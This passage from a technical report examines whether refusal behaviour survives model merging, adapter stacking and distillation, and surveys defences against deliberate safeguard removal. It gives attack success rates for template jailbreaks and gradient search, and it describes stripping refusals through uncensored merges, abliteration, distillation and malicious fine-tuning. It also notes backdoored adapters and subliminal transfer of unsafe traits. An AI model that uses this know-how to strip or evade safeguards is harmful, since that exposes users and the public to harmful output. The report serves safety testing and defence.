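The developer could also publish a probe like Cao and colleagues'. Its reading just before the reply ranks fine-tunes of one model by how much refusal they have lost, without generating or judging any answers. Its reading at the end of the request could help a deployer flag harmful requests. The probe would need recalibrating for that use, because the original models' probes caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets at their standard threshold.

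## Merged models and stacked adapters

Merging combines fine-tuned models by doing arithmetic on their weights. It involves no training, so a modifier can't protect refusals by adding safety examples or constraining the updates, as they could during fine-tuning. The safety of the merged model depends on which models the modifier combines, in what proportions, and how their changes interact.

### How a merge works

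Most merging methods need a base, meaning the common ancestor of all the ingredients. This is often a released chat model that has already had safety training. If θ_base stands for its weights and θ_i for the weights of one fine-tune, the difference τ_i = θ_i − θ_base records what that fine-tuning changed. The merged model is

θ_merge = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …,

where each λ sets the strength of one ingredient.

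A toy model has two weights, 0.50 and −0.20. Maths training moves them to 0.58 and −0.22, and coding training moves them to 0.46 and −0.10. The changes are (0.08, −0.02) for maths and (−0.04, 0.10) for coding. Merging both at strength 0.5 gives 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.52 for the first weight and −0.20 − 0.01 + 0.05 = −0.16 for the second. Because the two strengths of 0.5 add up to 1, this is also the plain average of the two fine-tunes.

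In this example, fine-tuning for maths and fine-tuning for coding change each weight in opposite directions, so each partly cancels the other. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds the changes together anyway. TIES drops the smallest changes and, where the rest conflict, keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. DARE deletes changes at random and scales up the rest. None of the three methods treats changes that affect refusal differently.

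The ingredients need a common ancestor because the units inside a network can sit in any order without affecting its output. Two models trained from scratch will usually have the same feature in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning leaves the order largely intact, as Song and Zheng explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). They also give a bound for the even average of two trained models. Its loss exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

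(K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where K limits how sharply the loss curves. Fine-tunes of one model lie close together, which keeps the bound small. But it applies only to the loss that training minimised. If the training data contained no refusals, a merge could satisfy the bound and still refuse much less.

### The effect of a single ingredient

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called SkillSafe-Bench and used it to test 120 merged models. They made the merges by combining three base models with two ingredients, using four merging methods at five strengths. The ingredients were a harmless maths fine-tune and a public "uncensored" model whose maker had removed its refusals. Each merged model was given 400 harmful requests, and a reply counted as harmful only if two AI judges both labelled it harmful.

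The table gives the harmful-compliance rate in percent, averaged over the four methods, at three of the five strengths.

| Base | Ingredient | Unmerged base | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.6 | Strength 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 20 | 17 | 9 | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncensored | 20 | 26 | 47 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 17 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Uncensored | 17 | 19 | 30 | 54 |
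| Mistral-7B | Maths | 48 | 51 | 65 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | Uncensored | 48 | 51 | 60 | 64 |

A cautious reading is that the maths ingredient left Qwen and Llama no less safe on fixed prompts. Both models appeared to become safer, but this was mostly due to an error in the judging. The judges had flagged many replies to copyright requests that a stricter check for word-for-word copying cleared.

The uncensored ingredient weakened safety more as its strength rose. At strength 1.0, task arithmetic with one ingredient reproduces that ingredient, since θ_base + (θ_i − θ_base) = θ_i. The 61% and 54% are therefore essentially the uncensored models' own rates, and the results at lower strengths show how much the base model reduces them. At strength 0.2, Llama's rate rose by only 2 points.

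Mistral's refusals were weak to begin with, and merging in the maths model weakened them as much as merging in the uncensored one did. Ma and colleagues conclude that a weakly protected base model loses safety in any merge. But the loss probably comes from the maths fine-tuning, because the maths model at full strength has the same 65% rate as the merge at 0.6.

The four methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other, which Ma and colleagues take as evidence that the ingredient matters and the method doesn't. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, with only one ingredient, TIES has no conflicting changes to resolve, and a weighted average with the base is the same calculation as task arithmetic. The methods could differ more when a modifier combines several fine-tunes.

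*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) describes merging a fine-tuned model with the model it came from, which reduced the loss of safety and still improved performance on the new task. Merging a chat model with the pretrained model from before safety training can instead weaken safety. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), such merges lowered the scores of Gemma and Qwen chat models on a toxicity test towards those of their pretrained models. Their scores on hazardous knowledge barely changed, and the paper argues that these merges add no new risk because the pretrained models are already public.

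### Merging several safe models

Early research concentrated on poorly aligned source models. Hammoud and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, showed that a merged model can pick up unsafe behaviour from just one of them, and proposed using synthetic safety data to help choose the merging weights. They measured safety by having a classifier label replies to fixed prompts.

A merged model may refuse harmful requests reliably if every model in the merge does, at least when the requests are plainly worded. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models separately on each of five harmless datasets covering maths, coding and general instructions. They then merged each model's fine-tunes in pairs, giving ten merges per model. On average, the merges of Llama-2 7B and 13B fulfilled none of the plainly worded harmful requests,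 and the merges of the other four models fulfilled 1% to 4%.

This is the best evidence that merging doesn't in itself remove refusals, but the conditions were favourable. The fine-tuning was light, with one pass through each dataset at a low learning rate, and the fine-tuned models' harmful-compliance rates were near zero before merging. In other experiments, fine-tuning on some of the same data, such as Alpaca, removed much of the models' refusal behaviour. The evidence here doesn't cover merges of models weakened in that way.

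### Fixed prompts and adaptive attacks

A fixed-prompt test gives every model the same requests in the same words, once each. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep rewording the request. An adaptive test imitates this by searching for wording that gets a harmful answer from the model being tested, without changing its weights.

Ma and colleagues tried several attacks on a random 50 of their 400 requests. The strongest was a template attack, which puts each request in several publicly known jailbreak framings and keeps the reply that looks least like a refusal. The attack is only partly adaptive, because it uses the same framings for every model. It still succeeded on 66% to 76% of requests against the Qwen2.5-7B maths merges and 22% to 24% against the Llama ones. The two groups had looked about equally safe on fixed prompts.

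A search guided by the model's own gradients gave lower rates but the same ranking. It raised the rates for the Qwen maths merges from 10–24% to 28–38%, while those for the Llama merges stayed at or below 12%. Running the search for five times as many steps raised the rate for one Qwen merge to 40% and left its Llama counterpart at 12%.

The unmerged Qwen model failed on 76% of requests under the same templates, and the maths merges were no worse, so these results do not show that merging made Qwen fragile. The next table compares four bases, with all merges at strength 0.6. Each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate on fixed prompts, then the rate under the template attack, both in percent.

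| Base | Unmerged | With maths | With an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 → 76 | 10 → 70 | 46 → 72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 → 54 | 14 → 70 | 28 → 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 → 64 | 2 → 60 | 14 → 58 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 → 16 | 14 → 14 | 42 → 72 |

Gemma was the safest model on fixed prompts but one of the weakest under attack, with or without merging. Phi-4-mini resisted the templates until adding the uncensored ingredient raised its rate from 16% to 72%, so the merge did cause the damage in that case. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's rate rose from 54% to 70% with the maths ingredient, but that is only eight more replies out of 50, too few to be sure the merge had an effect.

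A tester needs to run both fixed prompts and template attacks. In Qwen2.5-7B, the uncensored ingredient more than doubled compliance on fixed prompts. The template attack alone would have missed this, because the original model already failed most of the time under the templates. Gemma would have seemed very safe to someone who ran only fixed prompts.

The results also depend on the attack. The gradient search that doubled the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B's rate had almost no success against Gemma, with rates of 0% on the original model and 4% on its maths merge. A conversational attack that escalates over several turns succeeded on only 20% of requests against the unmerged Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the attacker was a small model. A requirement that covers attacks should therefore name more than one and specify the settings for each.

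It should also state how often the original model fulfils harmful requests under each attack. The Qwen2.5-7B maths merge was no less safe than the original under the templates, so it would pass even though it fulfilled 70% of harmful requests.

### Stacking adapters

An adapter is already a stored difference, so combining adapters uses the same arithmetic as merging. With two or more of them, a weight matrix W becomes

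W + s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂ + …,

where B_i and A_i are the thin matrices of each adapter and s_i is its strength.

A modifier can fold this sum into the weights once and publish the result. *LoRASpace* (2026), which proposes a faster way to combine adapters, calls this a static merge. A deployer can instead keep the adapters separate and add their contributions as the model runs, which gives the same output apart from rounding. This difference matters for testing because a deployer that adds adapters at run time can choose a new set for each request, so the combined model never exists as a file that someone could download and check.

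Stacking may be uncommon. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 20.7% of requests to a commercial image generator used one adapter and 1.6% used several. The rate may differ for language models, since their users want different things from adapters.

Testing adapters one at a time is still not enough, because their effects don't add up. The weights are sums, but later layers can amplify or cancel each layer's output. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes merges in which traces of a model's reasoning came back without an attacker's involvement, and attributes this to conflicts in the final layers. That behaviour is different from harmful compliance, but Ding (2026) reported in *Colluding LoRA* that individually harmless adapters can also be unsafe when combined.

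Testing every combination of adapters quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. Twenty adapters give 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations of two or more (2²⁰ − 20 − 1), even if each adapter has a single fixed strength. Adding a twenty-first adapter creates 20 new pairs but roughly doubles the total number of combinations. A deployer that allows at most two adapters at once has 210 cases to test, including single adapters, and one that allows three has 1,350. Capping the number of adapters per request is probably the easiest way to keep testing manageable.

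### Adapters made for another version

An adapter stores changes to the weights of one particular base model. Adding it to a different version of that model, even one with the same architecture, applies those changes to weights they were not fitted to.

It is easy to pick the wrong public adapter. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and sampled 40 for each model. Of the 80 adapters, 62 loaded, but 41 of those named a different base model in their configuration files. Another 11 of those that loaded changed almost nothing. Only six of the 80 passed both checks, all of them for Llama. Many of the mismatched adapters may work well on the model they were made for, so the figures measure how often a search leads to the wrong file, not how many adapters are defective.

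A single incompatible adapter can greatly reduce a merged model's accuracy. The unmerged Llama 3.1 model solved 70.7% of a set of maths problems, and adding four suitable adapters at full strength lowered this to 61.5%. Also adding an adapter made for Llama 3, which its download page presented as suitable for Llama 3.1, lowered the score to 38.1%.

Aharon and colleagues measured maths and coding, not refusal, so the effect of a wrong base on safety is unknown. Their results are still relevant to the usefulness condition in a survival requirement. In the main experiment, the merge of four suitable adapters at full strength kept 85% of the original maths score and 71% of the coding score, so a requirement that allows a 10% loss would not cover it. At half strength, it kept nearly all of the maths score and 89% of the coding score. A developer who tests only full-strength merges might therefore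 exclude them all as too damaged, and never test the lower-strength merges that people would want to use.

### Checks before merging

The first check is to compare the base named in each adapter's configuration file with the exact model it will join. This check caught the Llama 3 adapter, which a quick behavioural test missed. On ten short prompts, the adapter changed the model's predictions no more than some legitimate adapters did, and the damage appeared only on the full maths test.

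The second check measures how much the adapter changes the model's weights. It squares every entry of the adapter's contribution sBA, sums the squares across all layers, and takes the square root. Aharon and colleagues required a value of at least 1.0. One supposed coding adapter scored 0.02 and had no measurable effect on the model. Including such an adapter in a test would overstate how thoroughly the merge was tested.

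An adapter can pass both of these checks and still be dangerous. Aharon and colleagues point out that an adapter with the right base and a large change could contain a backdoor. The checks show only that an ingredient matches its label, so its effect on refusal needs a separate test.

Ma and colleagues propose a check on the weights themselves. They subtract an abliterated copy of the base from the base, find the main directions of that difference, and compute

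overlap = ‖Pτ‖² / ‖τ‖²,

where τ is the ingredient's difference from the base and P keeps only the part of τ that lies along those directions. An overlap near 1 means that the ingredient changes almost nothing except what abliteration changed. Maths, code, medical, finance and legal fine-tunes all scored about 0.001, and the uncensored model in the benchmark scored 0.99.

That separation looks decisive, but the uncensored model came from the same abliteration recipe that defined the directions. Ma and colleagues then checked six public uncensored versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

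| Checkpoint | Overlap | Harmful-compliance rate before merging |
|---|---|---|
| Abliterated with the same recipe | 0.99 | 61% |
| Uncensored by other means, A | 0.32 | 68% |
| Uncensored by other means, B | 0.29 | 67% |
| Uncensored by other means, C | 0.003 | 21% |
| Uncensored by other means, D | 0.002 | 42% |
| Fine-tuned to stop refusing | 0.001 | 63% |

Merging the last model at strength 0.6 raised Qwen's harmful-compliance rate from 20% to 47%, even though its overlap was the same as a law fine-tune's. A harmless Alpaca fine-tune also had a low overlap, 0.034, and raised the rate to 28%. Low overlap is therefore no reason to accept an ingredient, although high overlap is a good reason to reject one.

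The same calculation can repair some merges. SubSafe-Merge, also from Ma and colleagues, removes the overlapping part of each ingredient before adding it. With the same-recipe uncensored model, this lowered Qwen's rate on fixed prompts from 46% to 18%, slightly below the original's, and kept its maths score at 80%. With the first of the other uncensored models in the table, the rate fell from 62% to 42%, and with the fine-tuned one it fell only from 47% to 45%. The repair also left Qwen's rate under the template attack at 76%, the same as the unmerged model's, because the base model already had that weakness.

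Ma and colleagues acknowledge that testing an ingredient's refusals directly is more sensitive than measuring its overlap. Testing a public model this way takes minutes and would have exposed at least five of the six checkpoints. The modifier still has to test the finished merge, since safe ingredients could interfere with each other.

### Which merges a developer can test

A developer can test merges made from files that already exist, such as its own adapters, the most downloaded fine-tunes of its model, and the pretrained version if it has released one. If it picks ten public fine-tunes and allows one or two at a time, each at one of three strengths, there are 30 merges with one fine-tune and 405 with two (45 pairs × 9 combinations of strengths), for a total of 435. Testing only strength 0.5 reduces the total to 55.

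Fixed prompts are fast enough to run at that scale. Ma and colleagues report that their 400 requests took minutes per merge on one graphics card. Their gradient attack took about three hours per merge for 50 requests, so running it on all 435 merges would take about 54 days. A developer could run the fixed prompts and the templates on every merge and the gradient attack on only a sample, as long as the requirement makes clear which merges received which test.

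The requirement should identify every ingredient by its checksum, because a modifier can replace an adapter file without changing its name. It should also give the merging method, the range of strengths and the maximum number of ingredients. Testing a few strengths doesn't prove that the ones in between are safe. The steady rise in the uncensored merges suggests that large, unexpected changes between neighbouring strengths are uncommon with a single ingredient, but there is no comparable evidence for three or four ingredients.

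A merge with an uncensored model needs its own entry. The developer can easily test such a merge and report how the rate of compliance with harmful requests rises with the uncensored model's share. When that share is high, however, the result is close to the uncensored model, and no merging method can be expected to keep refusals that the main model in the merge lacks.

A developer can't list most of the possible merges in advance. It can't test a fine-tune that someone will upload next year or an adapter that a company keeps private, and it can't know which adapters a deployer will switch on for a particular request. Even the existing files allow too many combinations. The 170,000 derivatives reported for Qwen would make more than 14 billion pairs, although differences in size and version rule out most of them. The developer could instead set a general rule for acceptable ingredients, such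 as requiring fine-tunes of this exact release that refuse at least 95% of a named set of requests. Such a rule would screen out many bad ingredients, but two models that meet it could still produce a merge that doesn't.

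## Distilled models

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the text or probabilities that a teacher model produces. Unlike quantization or merging, this doesn't require changing the developer's released weights. The student can start from random weights, another company's pretrained model or a copy of the teacher. A safeguard that makes the released weights hard to retrain can therefore only matter if the student starts as a copy of the teacher.

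The simplest method fine-tunes the student on answers that the teacher wrote. A richer one also copies the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, minimised

L = (1 − α)·L_text + α·D(teacher, student),

where L_text is the usual fine-tuning loss on reference answers, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and α was 0.5. The training text can come from a dataset or from the teacher. In on-policy distillation the student writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities at each token.

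The best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, most of them maths, code and other reasoning problems. Only the largest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, was already a chat model before the fine-tuning.

Refusals, dangerous abilities and resistance to later tampering can each pass to a student or fail to, and the evidence is different for each.

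### Whether refusals pass

R1's refusals mostly did not carry over to the models distilled from it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that R1 underwent reinforcement learning with a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, but that DeepSeek documented no such training for the distilled models. Political prompts are a natural test because R1 refuses so many of them. *R1dacted* (2025) gave 10,030 politically sensitive prompts to all six distilled models, and only a very small proportion of the replies showed R1's usual forms of censorship.

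*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter student with its teacher and with the Llama model it started from. The table gives the percentage of safe responses.

| Test | Llama 3.3 before distillation | R1, the teacher | The student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety policies | 52.9 | 51.6 | 46.0 |
| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1 | 7.4 | 22.3 |
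| Running malicious code | 70.4 | 49.6 | 43.2 |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The student was less safe than its starting model on every test. On two of them it was also less safe than its teacher, so imitating R1 can't fully explain the drop in safety. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning damaged Llama's safety training, as fine-tuning on harmless data often does.

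Results differed for other students. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) added text to harmful requests to nudge models towards complying. The 70-billion-parameter student fulfilled 58.6% of one set of requests, compared with 7.9% for a Llama chat model. That chat model was Llama 3.1, but DeepSeek lists Llama 3.3 as the student's starting point, so the difference between versions may explain some of the gap. Two Qwen students resisted the same attack better than the models they were compared with. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), the six students were about 2% less accurate than their starting models at identifying risky content but gave fewer harmful responses.

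### How prompts decide what the student learns

A student learns its teacher's behavior only from the teacher's outputs on prompts the modifier chooses. If none of those prompts is harmful, the outputs won't include refusals of harmful requests, even if the teacher refuses them reliably.

Budathoki and colleagues tested this by distilling safety-trained chat models into other safety-trained chat models, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The harmful-compliance rate of a small Gemma student rose from 16.0% to 51.4% on one benchmark. On another, a Llama student's rate rose from 12.2% to 39.8% and a Qwen student's from 17.7% to 30.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, with no teacher, raised the rate about as much for Gemma (to 53.2%) and Qwen (to 31.9%) but less for Llama (to 22.5%). Most of the safety loss in Gemma and Qwen therefore looks like the usual side effect of fine-tuning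 on harmless data, which the safety-trained teachers did not prevent.

Prompt format mattered too. When the researchers removed the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, Gemma's rate rose only to 19.2% and Qwen's stayed at 17.8%, although Llama's still reached 29.8%. The students also improved much less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the format given to the student. The cause seems more complicated, because in their results Gemma's rate stayed below 19% whenever only one of the two models received the chat format.

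Adding harmful prompts to the training data so that the student copies the teacher's refusals can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes training three student models on 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages, each paired with a refusal from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became less safe on a separate set of jailbreaks. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) finds that a safety gap between teacher and student remains even when the student also copies the teacher's reasoning about safety, and traces part of the student's unreliability to its original base model.

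A modifier can also do the reverse and delete every refusal from the training data. The student then sees a teacher that always answers.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Prompts don't fully control what a student learns from its teacher. In work first released in 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. A teacher told to love cats continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

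The explanation depends on the two models sharing their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) writes the teacher as θ₀ + εΔ, where θ₀ is the shared starting point, Δ is the direction of the change that gave the teacher its trait, scaled to length one, and ε is the size of that change. If training on the teacher's numbers moves the student from θ₀ by a step δ, its squared distance from the teacher changes by

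‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·Δ).

This is negative when the step is small and points partly along Δ. Cloud and colleagues showed that, under suitable conditions, imitating the teacher's outputs moves the student partly along Δ, whatever the outputs are about, so the student picks up some of the trait. The argument gives no reason to expect transfer between models with different starting weights, and Cloud and colleagues observed none.

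Later work found that starting from the same model greatly helps traits pass from teacher to student but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student came from the same 160-million-parameter model, 97% of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, typically by 35 percentage points. When they came from models with different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% of students did, typically by less than one point. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

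The effect is also fragile. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves 50.4% of the time when the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) matched the one from training. With an empty system prompt, it did so 12.9% of the time, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model. They saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, although Tang and colleagues did in a much smaller model. A tester who uses a different system prompt from the modifier's could easily miss an inherited trait.

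Weakened refusal can pass from a teacher model to its student through answers to harmless prompts. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusals in two chat models to varying degrees and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They then trained students from the same two model families on the answers. At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%. A control student, trained on answers from the normal teacher, complied with 6%. For Llama 2, the teacher complied with 97%, the student with 33% and the control with 2%. Under milder suppression, the Llama 2 teacher complied with 45% of harmful requests but its student with only 5%.

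The study didn't check whether disturbing the teacher in a random direction would have had the same effect. Even so, a model distilled from an "uncensored" relative could lose refusals without any harmful examples in the data, and screening the data would not reveal the problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that act through software tools. In students trained on filtered data, unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting and 20.0 in another, with large differences between training runs. The paper argues for treating a model's teachers as part of its safety record.

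### Whether dangerous abilities pass

Distillation is meant to pass on abilities, and there is no reason to expect harmful ones to be an exception. Zhou and colleagues had the models try to trick a simulated victim and graded their social-engineering skill from 0 to 5. Llama 3.3 scored 1.61, R1 scored 2.89, and the student scored 1.96. The student's unsafe answers to other harmful questions were also more helpful than Llama's, so it was less safe and somewhat more capable.

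Distillation can fail to transfer an ability that the teacher never displays, even if it is still in the teacher's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with standard unlearning methods, which train a model to lose a chosen ability. As usual, the model recovered its Korean quickly when fine-tuned on Korean text. A student that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the unlearned model learned Korean much more slowly, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. Results were similar for multiplication and division.

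Starting the student from random weights was essential. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues trained the original bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of a model trained only on English. The bilingual model still relearned Korean quickly, while a student trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model did not.

This limits what the result means for downstream users. Few of them can afford to train a model from scratch, so most start from a pretrained model that may already contain dangerous knowledge. Distilling from a teacher that lacks this knowledge neither adds to it nor erases it.

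Lee and colleagues offer a cheaper compromise called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student starts from

(1 − α)·θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α runs from 0 (no damage) towards 1 (nearly a fresh start). More damage gives more resistance to relearning but costs more to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data for 60% to 80% of the computing. Those were small experiments with languages and arithmetic. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model also became more resistant, but its general knowledge score fell by about 5%, and rival methods offered a similar trade-off.

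### Whether tamper resistance passes

In Lee and colleagues' bilingual experiment, two models with nearly identical outputs differed greatly in how easily further training changed them. A student trained to copy a hardened model's answers may therefore gain none of that model's resistance to further training.

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues found that a distilled model can inherit some of its teacher's resistance to later fine-tuning if the modifier sets out to transfer it. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers built safety into its pretraining by rewriting moderately unsafe web pages with safer context and turning the worst into refusals and educational articles. After the same chat and safety training, SafeLM keeps its refusals under later fine-tuning much better than SmolLM2-1.7B, its ordinary counterpart, but SafeLM is a much weaker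 model.

The students were SmolLM2 and two larger Llama models. Each student wrote its own continuations of prompts from SafeLM's safety data, and training minimised

Σ_l D(p_l, q_l),

where p_l and q_l are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the next token at position l. This term had a weight of 0.7. The other 0.3 went to ordinary chat and safety examples, to keep the student useful. The Llama models split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so for them the researchers first matched up stretches of text and used a related measure.

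Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on a set of maths problems. The table shows harmful-compliance rates before and after that fine-tuning, in percent, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Student | Ordinary safety training | Distilled from SafeLM |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2.6 → 14.2 | 0.2 → 5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6 → 18.7 | 1.7 → 11.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5 → 16.7 | 0.4 → 11.9 |

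SafeLM's own rate rose from 0.2% to 0.8%, so the students gained only part of its resistance, and the Llama models gained less than SmolLM2. The SmolLM2 student kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four tests compared with SafeLM's 27.4%. The method needed both SafeLM as the teacher and text written by the student. When SmolLM2 learned from text that SafeLM had written, its rate still rose to 15.5% after the maths fine-tuning, and with an ordinary safety-trained teacher it rose to 15.8%.

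Maths is a mild test, since fine-tuning on it usually does little damage to refusals. Shang and colleagues also ran a harsher test, replacing some of the maths problems with harmful questions and answers. With 10% harmful data, the distilled SmolLM2 complied with 51.0% of a set of harmful requests and the ordinary one with 57.4%. The advantage disappeared at 20% and above, although SafeLM itself still complied with only 23.2% of the requests at 20%. Distillation therefore passed on some protection against accidental damage but very little against a determined attacker.

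They also tried to remove a student's knowledge of hazardous biology by distilling from a teacher whose developers had filtered that material out of its training data. The student, Zephyr-7B, already had the knowledge. After distillation it answered 31.3% of hazardous biology questions correctly, and after maths fine-tuning 32.0%. Maths fine-tuning raised the score of a conventionally unlearned Zephyr from 28.1% to 36.3%. However, the test did not include retraining the student on biology. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a student that once had the knowledge could recover it quickly with such training.

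### What the original developer can offer

A general survival requirement makes little sense for distillation. The formula treats a modified copy as a product of the released weights θ, but a student also depends on its starting weights, the prompts and the training method, all of which the modifier chooses. Someone could take a model that never refuses and train it on the developer's model's answers to maths problems. The student would still comply with harmful requests, and the developer could not have prevented this.

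The usefulness condition also fails. A student with 1.5 billion parameters will usually score far below 90% of what its 671-billion-parameter teacher scores, so a requirement with that condition would not cover the student, however dangerous it was. Even without the condition, it is unclear whether to compare the student with its teacher or with the model it started from.

A developer can make a narrower claim about a fixed recipe that specifies the starting model, prompts, format and training method, and report the student's safety alongside that of the starting model and the teacher. It could also make a claim about what its own model adds to the student. For example, if it kept hazardous biology out of its model's training data, it could test whether students know more hazardous biology after training on the model's outputs.

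An official student gives users a tested alternative to making their own. The developer controls every choice in making it and can set a survival requirement for it, as for any other release. (Who counts as the provider of an outsider's student is a legal question.) But a student isn't safe just because it is official. DeepSeek reported maths, science and coding results for its six students. The team behind the Chinese safety tests later gave those students extra safety training, which made them safer than both the versions DeepSeek released and the models it had started from.

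Developers can also publish safety data for others to mix into their own distillation data. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) lists several public sets made for reasoning models, including SafeChain, STAR-1 and UnsafeChain. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that data written by a different family of models can make a student safer but somewhat worse at reasoning, even when teacher and student are of similar size. It therefore helps to publish the prompts as well as the answers, so that a modifier can have the student write its own replies and use the developer's model to correct them. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a model can gradually become less safe when it is repeatedly trained on its own harmless outputs, so students also need retesting after each round of distillation.

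## Deliberate removal of safeguards and the defences against it

In this section, an attacker is anyone who sets out to remove a safeguard, lawfully or not. Attackers have a lasting advantage over the developer, who acts once, before release. They can then study the finished weights, choose the data, method and length of the attack, and go back to the original file after every failure.

A developer can't offset the attacker's advantage by training its defence for longer. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the attacker chooses a budget after seeing the defence, so protection has to hold at budgets larger than any the developer tried.

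Attackers can train the model on compliant answers to harmful requests, which researchers call malicious fine-tuning. They can edit the weights directly, as in abliteration, or leave the weights unchanged and interfere while the model runs, for example by prefilling its reply. Most proposed defences address only malicious fine-tuning.

### Resisting harmful training, or breaking under it

An attack succeeds only if the model then complies with harmful requests and is still useful, so a defence can aim to prevent either.

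Anchoring defences are designed to keep the model from learning to comply, so that the attacker's training makes little progress. Self-destruction defences let the harmful training proceed but are designed to make the model useless as a result. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences, of which twelve mainly use anchoring and three mainly use self-destruction. *Fool's Gold*, a paper from August 2026, proposes a third approach, defensive deception against people who try to remove safeguards.

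All fifteen build on an ordinary safety loss,

L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L_s is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_c is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. Malicious fine-tuning works by lowering another quantity, the harmful loss L_h, which is low when the model readily produces compliant answers to harmful requests. Zloczower and colleagues sort what the defences add to L_align into four templates.

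Robust-alignment methods train the model to stay safe when something disturbs it:

L₁(θ) = max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ).

Here δ is a change to the model's weights or internal activations, Δ is the set of changes the developer prepares for, and "max" selects the most damaging one. λ sets how much ordinary ability counts. Vaccine, for example, perturbs the activations at every layer while training the model to refuse.

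Information-removal methods try to erase what an attacker would build on:

L₂(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h).

D_h is a set of harmful requests and answers. R_purge is a penalty that falls as the model's internal activity on those examples loses its useful structure. The weights α and β set the strength of the two added terms. Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on D_h. RepNoise, the best-known method of this kind, pushes the model's internal activity on harmful examples towards random noise.

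Look-ahead methods rehearse the attack:

L₃(θ) = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), where θ′ = SimAttack(θ; D_h).

SimAttack is a short simulated attack on the current weights, θ′ is the model it produces, and R is a penalty on that model. The formula can serve either strategy, depending on R. The defence is a form of anchoring if R is high when the attacked model complies with harmful requests, and it trains the model to self-destruct if R is high when the attacked model still works well on ordinary text.

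Coupling methods tie harmful learning to general damage without simulating an attack:

L₄(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c),

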